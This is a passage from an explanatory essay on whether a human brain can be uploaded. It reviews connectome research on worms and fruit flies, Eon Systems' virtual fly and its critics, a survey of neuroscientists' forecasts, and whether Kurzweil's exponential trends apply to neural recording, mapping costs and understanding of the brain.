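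## From a wiring diagram to an uploaded brain

Uploading a person would require a model of that person's brain, not of an average one like Blue Brain's. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for uploading, about a decade after he expected machines to match people. The usual proposal is to preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, image the slices with an electron microscope, and build a computer model from the images.

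The argument that this would work has three premises:

1. A person's memories and character depend on the structure of the brain, and the structure lasts when the brain's activity stops.
2. Technicians can preserve and scan that structure in enough detail.
3. Scientists can turn the scan into a running model in which each part affects the others as it did in the living brain.

If all three are true, the model will remember what the person remembered and act as the person would have acted. Whether it would be conscious or the same person is a separate philosophical question.

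### Objections to the three premises

The first premise has the best evidence. For some operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie point out that long-term memories survive this interruption, so they can't depend on continuous activity. But their survival doesn't show which structures hold them.

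Sebastian Seung, who had criticised Blue Brain's wiring, proposed an answer in his slogan "You are your connectome". He offered it as a hypothesis, reasoning that experience creates and removes synapses as well as changing their strength. He added that a modeller would need to know the strength of each synapse, the type of each neuron and how that type responds to signals. He also said that a map of synapses will not be enough if neurons exchange much of their information through chemicals that spread outside synapses.

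Kenneth Miller objected mainly to the second premise. In a 2015 essay for the New York Times, he saw no reason in principle why uploading could not happen in the very far future. But he thought scientists would need to know how each synapse's strength changes over time and how the proteins that control a neuron's behaviour are distributed along its branches. He doubted that any existing method could preserve all this in a dead brain.

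Advances in microscopy have partly met this objection. Electron microscopes show very little about which proteins a synapse contains. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, and attach coloured labels to particular proteins. But *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still lists reliably labelling 15 or more proteins in one highly expanded fly brain as a future project, and a synapse contains many more proteins than that.

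Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University who studies the worm *C. elegans*, disputed the third premise in a 2015 MIT Technology Review article criticizing companies that freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them. He argued that a connectome shows only that two neurons might affect each other, not how, which a modeller has to know. Even a perfect scan of the wiring would therefore not give scientists a model they could run.

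Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, objects that synapses change all the time. Wright reports in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* that Friston believes this makes the human connectome too complex for a computer ever to simulate fully. A simulation can account for constant change by starting from a snapshot and applying the rules by which synapses change. But the snapshot does not contain those rules, which remain in dispute.

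A model could also appear to succeed for the wrong reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentioned, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would have the memory unless the person had forgotten the event. Good imitation of behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an upload has worked if the tests cover only what its makers built in.

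Biologists already have complete wiring maps of the worm and the fruit fly. These animals show how much work remains once the scan exists.

### Why the worm has no accepted emulation

John White and colleagues spent 15 years making the 1986 wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, because they traced its 302 neurons by hand through printed microscope images. Their map, a composite of five worms, showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 electrical synapses and 2,000 junctions with muscles. Biologists have since mapped the brains of about ten individual worms. Two worms of the same age can differ in as many as 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections, although mostly the same neurons touch each other.

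OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, used the map to build a simulated worm that crawls. Its members had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so they filled the gaps with values from other species. Signals passed from the simulated neurons to the body but not back, so the worm could not respond to what it touched. In BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, signals pass in both directions. It simulates 136 of the neurons in detail, along with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards food as real worms do. But its makers had checked their models of only five neurons against electrical recordings. The wiring map alone did not supply the strengths of the connections, so they adjusted these until the network's activity resembled that of real worms.

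In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton directly tested how well the wiring predicts the flow of signals. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. Their atlas of these responses covers 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often did not travel as the wiring diagram predicted, partly because neurons also influenced one another through chemicals released outside synapses. The result strongly supports Hendricks and shows that Seung was right to make his hypothesis conditional.

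Other researchers have begun to map these chemical signals. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors that might detect them. In 2023 Isabel Beets and colleagues identified 461 pairs in which a peptide activates a receptor. Some peptides activate several receptors, and some receptors respond to several peptides. A related map of which neurons could communicate this way includes highly connected hubs. At least one neuropeptide triggers a response within seconds, so neuropeptides can't be treated as slow background influences. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides yet. But the maps suggest that biologists can measure much of what the connectome omits.

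Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains at MIT, says in McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that decades of failure with the worm show that a wiring diagram does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical identity of every connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. He is probably right that the diagram is not enough, but Randi's atlas is better evidence for this than the failures are, because few people have tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating any brain. Recordings are also scarce. One of the largest sets covers about 60 worms for 16 minutes each, and it records only half of each worm's neurons, less than twice a second.

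Some researchers have trained artificial neural networks on recordings of neural activity alone, without using a wiring diagram. With data from 284 worms, Quilee Simeon and colleagues could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. At the rate that more data improved the predictions, they would need about 8,400 worms to reach two minutes. Even then, they would have a simulation of worms in general, and it would not necessarily work the way a worm's brain does.

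Wiring might explain more in other animals than it does in the worm. Most of the worm's neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, and the worm relies unusually heavily on signals outside synapses.

### What the fly's wiring predicts

In 2024 an international consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model with very few additions. They modeled every neuron as a point neuron with the same simple electrical properties. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, and used predictions of each neuron's chemical messenger to decide whether that neuron excites or inhibits others. The only number they had to fit was the effect of a single synapse, which they chose so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make a neuron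 that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

They then activated other sensory neurons in the model and predicted which cells would respond and which ones the fly needed in order to feed or to groom its antennae. In experiments on real flies, 91 percent of 164 predictions were correct. One surprise was that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. This is a remarkable result for a model with one fitted number, and it is reasonable evidence against the view that a connectome reveals almost nothing about function.

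But the model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and it leaves out electrical synapses and most effects of chemicals such as dopamine. The tests also focused on feeding and grooming, instincts that all flies share. Uploading a brain depends on capturing what differs between individuals, and nobody has read a fly's memory from its connectome.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used a different method for the fly's visual system, also in 2024. The system repeats similar columns of cells, so they used detailed maps of a small region to build a network of about 45,000 neurons in 721 columns. They did not know the electrical properties of the 64 cell types, so they set them by training the network to detect movement in clips from an animated film, while keeping the wiring fixed. The trained network reproduced findings from many earlier experiments. For example, some of its cells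 responded to light and others to dark, and the right cell types preferred the right directions of movement. The network performed much worse when the researchers scrambled the wiring or the signs of the connections.

Their method works if scientists know what a circuit is for. Ila Fiete, who studies neural computation at MIT, considers early results of this kind promising. But she told the McGovern Institute that the challenge is to extend them to a whole brain, where nobody knows what most circuits do.

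In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar of Columbia University published a mathematical study of how far a network's wiring determines its activity. They simulated a "teacher" network that stood for a real brain, and trained "student" networks that had the same connections but unknown properties in each neuron. A student could often learn the teacher's task even though its neurons behaved quite differently from the teacher's. But students that also had to match recordings from a small share of the teacher's neurons usually predicted the activity of the rest. The study supports Hendricks's claim about wiring alone, but shows that modellers may need to record from far fewer neurons than they model.

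Another proposal is to activate neurons and measure how strongly they affect one another, as Randi's group did in the worm. The fly's brain has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, too many to test. Dean Pospisil and colleagues pointed out that only 0.01 percent of the pairs share a synapse, which leaves about two million. Testing only those pairs assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, which is often false in the worm.

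### Eon's uploaded fly

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks through a sandy landscape, stops to clean dust from its antennae, then finds some banana and eats. Beside it, a cloud of dots represents the activity of its brain. Wissner-Gross described this as "a copy of a biological brain" that was making a body move. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called it "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026).

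The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Eon had combined Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. (Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering.) The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate selected sensory neurons. Sugar activates taste neurons, for example, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
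2. Shiu's model calculates how the activity spreads through the brain.
3. The program reads a few output neurons, most of them descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the rest of the body. It converts their activity into simple commands to turn, walk forward, groom or feed.
4. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the joints. The body's new position then changes what the fly senses.

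A living fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. They send signals to a nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, which coordinates the legs. Eon's model has no nerve cord. The company compared its handful of neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but it means the simulated brain does not produce the walking that impressed viewers.

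Eon Systems also disclosed that its staff chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that the activity in the visual system was "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did. The model doesn't learn, and it largely lacks hunger and other internal states. The company wrote that its results did not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. All of this contradicts the word "uploaded". Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the result was not a full copy of a fly, and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

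Some of the sharpest criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body that can already walk and groom can hide a brain model's mistakes. Even random signals might look like a fly's behaviour after passing through such a body. The setting also offered so few choices that viewers could not tell whether the model was deciding anything. The foundation would judge an emulation by two tests, neither of which Eon reported: whether its neurons, including the cells that act as an internal compass, fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, and whether it has an individual's memories.

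Eon's next target is a mouse, which has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as the fly. Wright reports that the company expects to simulate it within two years, but no complete map of a mouse brain exists. The largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the whole. The McGovern Institute reports estimates that the full map will take another 10 to 15 years, and Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a projection that checking it will cost billions of dollars. Eon could run a network with as many neurons as a mouse brain much sooner, as others have done with as many as a human brain, but it could not call that network a copy of a mouse.

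### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's video, a University of Washington group showed that a realistic walk proves little. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's nervous system to a fly's body. Bing Wen Brunton's team had started the project in December, and she finished the paper on a flight to a conference after Eon's announcement, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

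The group built the sphinx as follows:

1. They simulated the worm's 302 neurons, set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and kept these strengths fixed.
2. They took a simulated fly's body with six legs, 42 motors to move them, and 148 sensors that report the position and movement of the legs and body.
3. They fed the sensor signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, ignoring whether a neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else.
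4. They placed an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, trained this network to make the legs move like those of real flies.

The sphinx walked realistically, with the leg angles and coordination of a fly. A worm has no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues concluded that nothing could be learned about either animal from the model, because all the learning took place in the added network. They thought that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain.

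They did not test that last claim, and it drew the most important criticism from the three scientists who reviewed the paper for the journal eLife. The first reviewer asked the group to shuffle the worm's connections, or replace them with a random network or some other simple system, and see whether the fly still walked. The second pointed out that worms wriggle rhythmically, so the trained network might have used that rhythm to time the fly's steps. The third made a similar point and suspected that a worm's brain would be much worse at driving behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. If the worm's rhythm did help the fly walk, the sphinx would be less meaningless than its makers believed.

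The third reviewer also asked how Brunton's group could have discovered that their model was useless if they had not designed it that way. A team that used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly might get an equally good walk and have no reason to doubt the model. The first reviewer thought the warning should cover any model with many adjustable numbers, not only those trained by reinforcement learning. That reviewer also noted that Eon had published no paper or code, so Brunton's group had to refute a poorly defined claim.

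Brunton's group built the sphinx by training a network to control every leg joint, whereas Eon connected known neurons to ready-made controllers. Both methods share a weakness, which is that someone watching the fly can't tell how much the connectome contributes. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a group at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body the way Eon did it might produce a walking fly.

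A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing ran the kind of comparison the reviewers wanted, though with a fly's connectome. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained networks with different wiring to control the same simulated body. One network had the fly's real connections, and another had them shuffled while keeping the same number at each neuron. They measured how far the simulated fly strayed from the intended angle under each network.

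| Network | Error when walking straight | Error in a sharp turn |
|---|---|---|
| Real fly connectome | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Shuffled connectome | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Random connections | 12.1° | 125.4° |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.8° | 13.9° |

The real wiring was best at both tasks and learned fastest. The shuffled networks had no differences in connection strength, which might have put them at a disadvantage, but the real connectome still did better when Jin and colleagues removed its differences too. Turaga was partly right, since even a shuffled brain can learn to walk a fairly straight line, but the fly's wiring helps, especially when the task is hard. The researchers also trained a set of numbers for every neuron, as well as the links to the senses and muscles. They therefore showed that a connectome is a good starting point for learning, but not that it works as it did in the fly.

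### What neuroscientists expect

Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists about uploading. Of these, 33 specialized in how the brain stores memories, and the rest were contributors to a conference on computational neuroscience. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and their strengths, and that molecular details matter less. Forty-six percent agreed that someone with perfect techniques could read a particular memory from a static snapshot of a brain, and 32 percent disagreed.

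The survey then asked how likely it was that someone could in theory use a brain preserved with chemicals and deep cooling to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories. The median answer was 40 percent if scientists had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62 percent if they had also recorded in detail from that animal's own brain cells beforehand. The difference fits the results from the worm and from Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, in which activity supplied information that wiring lacked.

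Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, mouse and human. The medians were:

| Animal | 10 percent confident | 50 percent confident | 90 percent confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The middle date for emulating a human brain is more than 80 years after Kurzweil's, and even the earliest is more than 30 years after his. But only about one in ten respondents put the chance of ever emulating a human brain below 10 percent. Most respondents therefore disagreed with Kurzweil about the date rather than about whether uploading is possible.

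The medians look more precise than they are. Of the people the survey reached, only 7 percent of the conference contributors and 12 percent of the memory specialists replied, and about a quarter of those who replied did not finish. On a related question, how likely it is that at least some memories could be decoded from a preserved brain, answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so few people held a view near the median of 41 percent. Respondents had to choose dates from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125. Two of the three researchers also work for organisations that preserve brains or bodies, and a group that supports cryonics research paid for the study. The researchers did reduce one source of bias by saying in the invitation only that the survey concerned the neuroscience of memory, which gave enthusiasts for uploading no special reason to reply.

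### Which animals are within reach

In 2026 the McGovern Institute asked researchers at MIT about uploading, and their answers were similarly divided. Fiete thought it could be possible. Alan Jasanoff, who develops brain imaging methods, found it hard to imagine how anyone could do it with present knowledge, but added "never say never". Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who builds AI tools for mapping brains, said scientists had not agreed on what would count as good enough. Some want only the right activity, while others insist on accurate biophysics. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists helped write the 2025 report on brain emulation, is more optimistic than the survey's respondents and expects a human emulation in perhaps a few decades.

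In that report, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend concentrating on the worm, the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish, whose brain has about 100,000 neurons. They do not treat a human brain as a near-term goal. Scientists can hope to map the wiring, molecules and activity of a single worm, fly or fish, and then remove details from a model one at a time to find out which ones matter. Measurements would then replace much of the argument between Miller and the optimists.

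The zebrafish may provide the first such test in an animal with a backbone. Young zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can record most of the living brain through a microscope. One group recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours as it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then imaged the same brain in enough detail to see synapses. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected its connectome to be ready in about a year. An earlier study by Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues gives some reason for hope. They mapped about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem, and a very simple model based on that wiring predicted how similar neurons in 20 other fish would respond to eye position.

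The zebrafish recording took only about one measurement a second, far too slow to catch individual spikes. For mammals the obstacle is more basic, because light and electrodes reach only a small part of a large brain at once. Anatomists can take as long as they need to scan a dead brain, but they can record activity only in a living one. Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect anyone to record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future. They hope instead to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, and then to apply those rules to larger brains. Uploading a person would depend on those rules, because nobody could record more than a small fraction of the person's neurons beforehand.

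## Whether exponential growth carries over to understanding the brain

Kurzweil's dates for understanding the brain and for uploading one depend on the premise that scientists' understanding of the brain will improve exponentially because computers and brain scanners do. He defended this premise mostly by example. Researchers have since measured how fast several such tools improve, but the claim about understanding is much harder to test because neuroscientists have not agreed on what to measure.

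### What made the genome project predictable

Kurzweil's favourite example was the Human Genome Project. Scientists planned to finish it in 15 years, and by his account they had sequenced only 1 percent of the genome at the halfway point. Critics multiplied seven years by a hundred and concluded that the project would take 700 years. Kurzweil replied that it was nearly done, because output was doubling every year and 1 percent is only seven doublings from 100 percent.

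His reasoning fits a short formula:

**time left = doubling time × log₂ (total ÷ amount done)**

For the genome this gives 1 year × log₂ 100, or about 6.6 years, which is close to what happened. The formula worked because Kurzweil had a value for every term. The total was about three billion letters, each letter was a fixed unit of progress, and he could measure the laboratories' speed from their output. The laboratories could also speed up by buying more machines, because they read each new stretch of DNA by much the same method. The gaps were measurable too. The 2003 sequence lacked about 8 percent of the genome, which other scientists filled in by 2022.

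Myers in effect asked for the same terms in 2010, when he demanded a baseline for the growth of understanding. He asked why, without one, the forecast should not be five years or fifty.

Kurzweil has a partial answer, because under the formula a bad guess about the baseline matters little if the doubling time is short. Suppose that in 2010 scientists understood only a millionth of what they needed to. If their understanding doubled every year, they would still finish in 20 years, by Kurzweil's date of 2030. If it doubled every seven years, they would need 140 years. Kurzweil's date therefore depends far more on the doubling time than on the baseline, and he had no measured doubling time for understanding.

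### Linden on data and insight

David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, accepted more of Kurzweil's argument than Myers did. In *The Singularity is Far*, Linden (2011) agreed that the tools were improving exponentially and that the mind resides entirely in the nervous system. But he rejected Kurzweil's claim that enough data about the brain's connections and activity would necessarily reveal how perception and decision-making work. He wrote that Kurzweil was "conflating biological data collection with biological insight", and that insight was growing only linearly.

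Linden's main example was also the genome. Biologists learned from the finished sequence that gene duplication is more common than they had thought, and that humans have fewer genes than expected, with more complicated controls. But they could not tell from the sequence how a fertilised egg becomes a newborn. Linden credited most of the big advances in genetics, such as the discovery of how chemical tags on DNA silence genes, to slow work in small laboratories. He made the same point about the Allen Brain Atlas, which shows where almost every gene is active in a mouse's brain. Researchers found it a wonderful tool, but it had led to few "Eureka!" moments.

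Linden also doubted Kurzweil's forecast that by the late 2020s, robots seven microns wide would travel through the brain and measure it from inside. He pointed out that the gaps between brain cells are minuscule and filled with proteins and sugars that have important functions. He compared the robot to a Volkswagen trying to cross a car park in which the cars stand half an inch apart. The robot would also need a power source and some way to evade the brain's immune cells.

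These examples show that collecting a large dataset does not by itself produce understanding, but they do not show that understanding grows linearly, because Linden had no unit for measuring it either. Even if growth were linear, forecasting a date would require knowing the rate. AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes later improved suddenly rather than steadily, though Linden could fairly reply that the program does not explain how a protein chain folds. A neuroscientist writing in Nautilus was similarly unsure that understanding had kept pace with the size of the datasets.

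The day after Linden's essay appeared, Cannon (2011) suggested in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding* that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it. If they could, the growth of data would matter more than the growth of insight.

### The complexity brake

Three months later, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that progress in understanding the brain slows itself down. In the extracts that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they describe a "complexity brake": scientists who study a natural system more deeply need more specialised knowledge and have to extend their theories in increasingly complex ways. In a passage from The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

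They also thought that discoveries come irregularly. Long periods of laboratory work alternate with flashes of insight, and occasionally a new theory makes scientists reconsider what they thought was settled. Kurzweil's schedule required a massive acceleration, so they did not expect human-level AI by 2045.

Allen and Greaves objected that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns was not a physical law and that such trends "work until they don't". Kurzweil replied on 19 October 2011 that a single technology does reach its limits, as vacuum tubes did when engineers could no longer shrink them, but that researchers then look harder for a replacement. He compared technical progress to a gas, whose overall behaviour is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints much of the exchange.

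The comparison with a gas suits quantities such as calculations per dollar, which have followed fairly smooth trends. It does not help forecast understanding of the brain. Physicists can predict how a gas behaves because they can measure its temperature and pressure, but Kurzweil had no comparable measure of what neuroscientists know.

His better answer was that the genome limits how complex the brain's innate design can be. Scientists can't keep finding more complexity in that design forever, so the brake must eventually ease, though we can't tell from this limit when it will.

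Allen and Greaves had no measurements of the complexity brake either. Even if each advance is harder than the last, growth can stay exponential as long as the effort grows too. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, yet the doublings had continued. A new theory can also simplify a subject, as the structure of DNA did for heredity. The complexity brake is a good reason to doubt that anyone can predict a precise date, but a weaker reason to think that understanding the brain will take longer than forecast.

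### How fast recordings have grown

Part of Kurzweil's premise can be checked against a 2011 survey, in which Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording recorded how many neurons researchers had observed at once in each of 56 studies going back to the 1950s. According to *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026), the number had doubled every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. This growth was exponential, as Kurzweil expected, but he had said that the amount of brain data doubled every year. Between his 2005 book and 2029, yearly doubling would multiply the number of neurons observed at once by about 17 million, while doubling every 7.4 years would multiply it by less than ten.

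Stevenson and Kording correctly predicted that experimenters would record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years. Many laboratories now routinely record hundreds or thousands of neurons with Neuropixels probes, which are silicon needles with thousands of recording sites. So exponential forecasts in neuroscience can work well for things that people can count.

Progress may also have sped up. *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) reports an updated doubling time of six years, then refits the data with a curve that allows the rate to change, which gives 3.6 years for electrodes. For imaging, which uses microscopes to record neurons that carry a fluorescent protein, a separate fit gives slightly under two years. Stevenson tried similar models for electrodes and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, though Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about seven. The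 estimates differ partly because some methods give more weight to the largest recordings.

The table applies these rates to the 86 billion neurons of a human brain. It starts from 5,000 neurons for electrodes and one million for imaging, roughly the largest recordings today.

| Method and estimate | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, 2011 | 7.4 years | 24 | 178 |
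| Electrodes, Stevenson's 2021 models | 4.5 to 5.6 years | 24 | 108 to 135 |
| Electrodes, fastest 2021 estimate | 3.6 years | 24 | 87 |
| Imaging, 2021 | about 2 years | 16 | 33 |

Even the fastest of the four trends would not reach a whole human brain until about 2059, and it is also the least reliable. In 2021, a group at Rockefeller University recorded about a million neurons in a mouse. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still gave about a million as the maximum, although doubling every two years would have raised it to four million. Imaging is also still too slow to detect every spike.

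*Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron* calculates that rigid electrodes could in principle record essentially every neuron in the cortex, if engineers used unconventional materials and found a way to remove the heat. However, nobody has a schedule for building such a device.

Counting neurons ignores how often an instrument measures each one. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the work by Zanichelli and colleagues, puts the growth in data acquisition at roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s, or a doubling every 4.3 years. Schons compares five cells measured 200 times a second in the 1980s with a million cells measured 20 times a second today. He calls this a thousandfold increase, but by his figures the increase is 20,000-fold, or a doubling about every three years. By any of these measures, brain data have grown more slowly than Kurzweil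 assumed.

### The price of a wiring diagram

Mapping the worm *C. elegans* in the 1980s cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Zanichelli and colleagues put recent work on larval zebrafish at roughly $100 per neuron, so the cost has halved about every five years. The summary of their report shows the cost heading towards $1 by 2030, which would require it to halve every nine months. That projection relies on new methods rather than the past trend.

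A neuron is also a less uniform unit than a letter of DNA. After microscopes image slices of a brain, software traces each cell from one slice to the next. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two, and people have to find and correct the errors. Schons reports that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. Proofreading a rodent neuron costs about $1,000, ten times the total cost per neuron in a small animal.

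In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete map of a mouse's brain would require twenty electron microscopes running for about five years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could last 17 years.

AI has since lowered the estimate considerably. In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, which learned what real neurons look like from thousands of examples that people had checked. It scores each possible join between two fragments by whether the result has plausible branches and proportions. Schons reports that it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That reduction would bring the Wellcome Trust's figures down to between $90 million and $260 million for proofreading and between $290 million and $560 million in total. Imaging would then be the larger expense,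 so eliminating the remaining proofreading costs would cut the total by less than half.

Schons thinks other new methods could cut the cost of a mouse map to $100 million and the time to five years, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. Extrapolating from the mouse, he estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion. The largest piece of human cortex mapped so far is a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, people have fully proofread only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that piece.

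Results from finished projects are more modest than the projections. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a program that learned from proofreaders' earlier decisions and then automatically joined fragments in a map of a male fruit fly's nervous system. The program did the equivalent of four years of one person's work, while estimates of the manual effort for such a map range from 50 to 100 years. The finished map has 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections and took ten years, according to a Russian news report, Darth Sahara's *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026).

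General-purpose AI models have been less useful for this work than specialised programs. In *ConnectomeBench*, Brown, Kirjner and colleagues (2025) asked language models to identify fragments, repair broken neurons and spot wrongly joined ones. The models identified fragments surprisingly well, scoring 52 to 82 percent, but the best still did worse than experts. The models tested, such as Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, are now several generations old, so current ones may do better.

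Money is also going into wider use of the technology. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) profiles Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome and who now wants to make the method available across biology. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse's brain by 2028 and to be ready to map the whole brain by 2033.

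### Data, hardware and theory

The cost of data matters because computing power is no longer the main obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* concludes that better brain models depend mainly on "more and higher quality experimental data", not on hardware or algorithms. Schons estimates that a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has. Modellers have had enough computing power for the worm for 40 years, but they still lack the measurements to set each neuron's properties. Kurzweil's strongest evidence, the falling price of computing, therefore concerns what is now the least important part of the problem for small animals.

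Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, instead thought that advances in molecular biology might eventually make data so plentiful that interpreting them would become the bottleneck. Linden believed this had already happened in genetics. The two views are compatible if they concern different goals. People who want to emulate a brain still lack data for their models, while those who want to explain one may have plenty of data but no theory, as Jonas and Kording found with the computer chip.

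### Looking for a measure of understanding

Kurzweil sometimes cited the brain regions that researchers had already modelled. Progress could be measured by counting these regions, but a model can reproduce a few of a region's responses and miss most of what it does, so ten modelled regions might represent a great deal of understanding or very little.

Stevenson and Kording tested something more precise. They asked how well a statistical model can predict when a neuron will fire, and whether the prediction improves as experimenters record more neurons at once. Models that treated each neuron separately did not improve at all. Models that included the influence of other recorded neurons did, and their accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, *N*:

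**accuracy ≈ a + b × log₂ N**

Here *a* and *b* are constants. Each doubling of *N* adds *b* to the accuracy, so if *N* doubles every seven years, accuracy rises by *b* every seven years. Exponential growth in data produced linear growth in predictive power, as Linden suspected.

This is the best quantitative support for his argument, but it has limits. Stevenson and Kording found the pattern in motor and visual cortex recordings that missed nearly all of each neuron's inputs, and they expected accuracy to level off once experimenters could record most of those inputs. Better models could also raise accuracy without any new data. Even perfect accuracy would not amount to understanding, because a program can predict spikes without anyone being able to explain what the neurons are doing.

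Researchers have begun to set common tests. ZAPBench, a benchmark released in 2025, uses the large zebrafish recording to test how well models predict what the fish's neurons will do next. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that their field still lacks standard criteria for progress, and they want tests that also cover behaviour and responses to deliberate interference with the brain.

Others have guessed at a rate. In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni considers a thousandfold increase in knowledge over 200 years. That requires growth of only 3.5 percent a year, which he finds easy to believe. At that rate, knowledge doubles every 20 years, so it would little more than double between 2005 and 2029. Growth can therefore be exponential and still slow, which was the point of Myers's penny in the bank.

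### What AI could change

All these trends describe research done mostly by people. If AI systems could do much of the work, past rates would be a poor guide, and Kurzweil's premise might come true for a reason other than the one he gave.

Some early evidence comes from neuroscience. In October 2026 researchers at OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research described a system of 1,946 AI agents that analysed existing results from mouse brains. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026), the agents produced leads for laboratory experiments in 32 minutes, and experts assessed a sample of their reports blind. Such work addresses the bottleneck Kording foresaw in interpreting data. But the study does not show a wider gain in scientific productivity. The leads still have to be tested on mice, whereas a computer can check a mathematical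 proof by itself.

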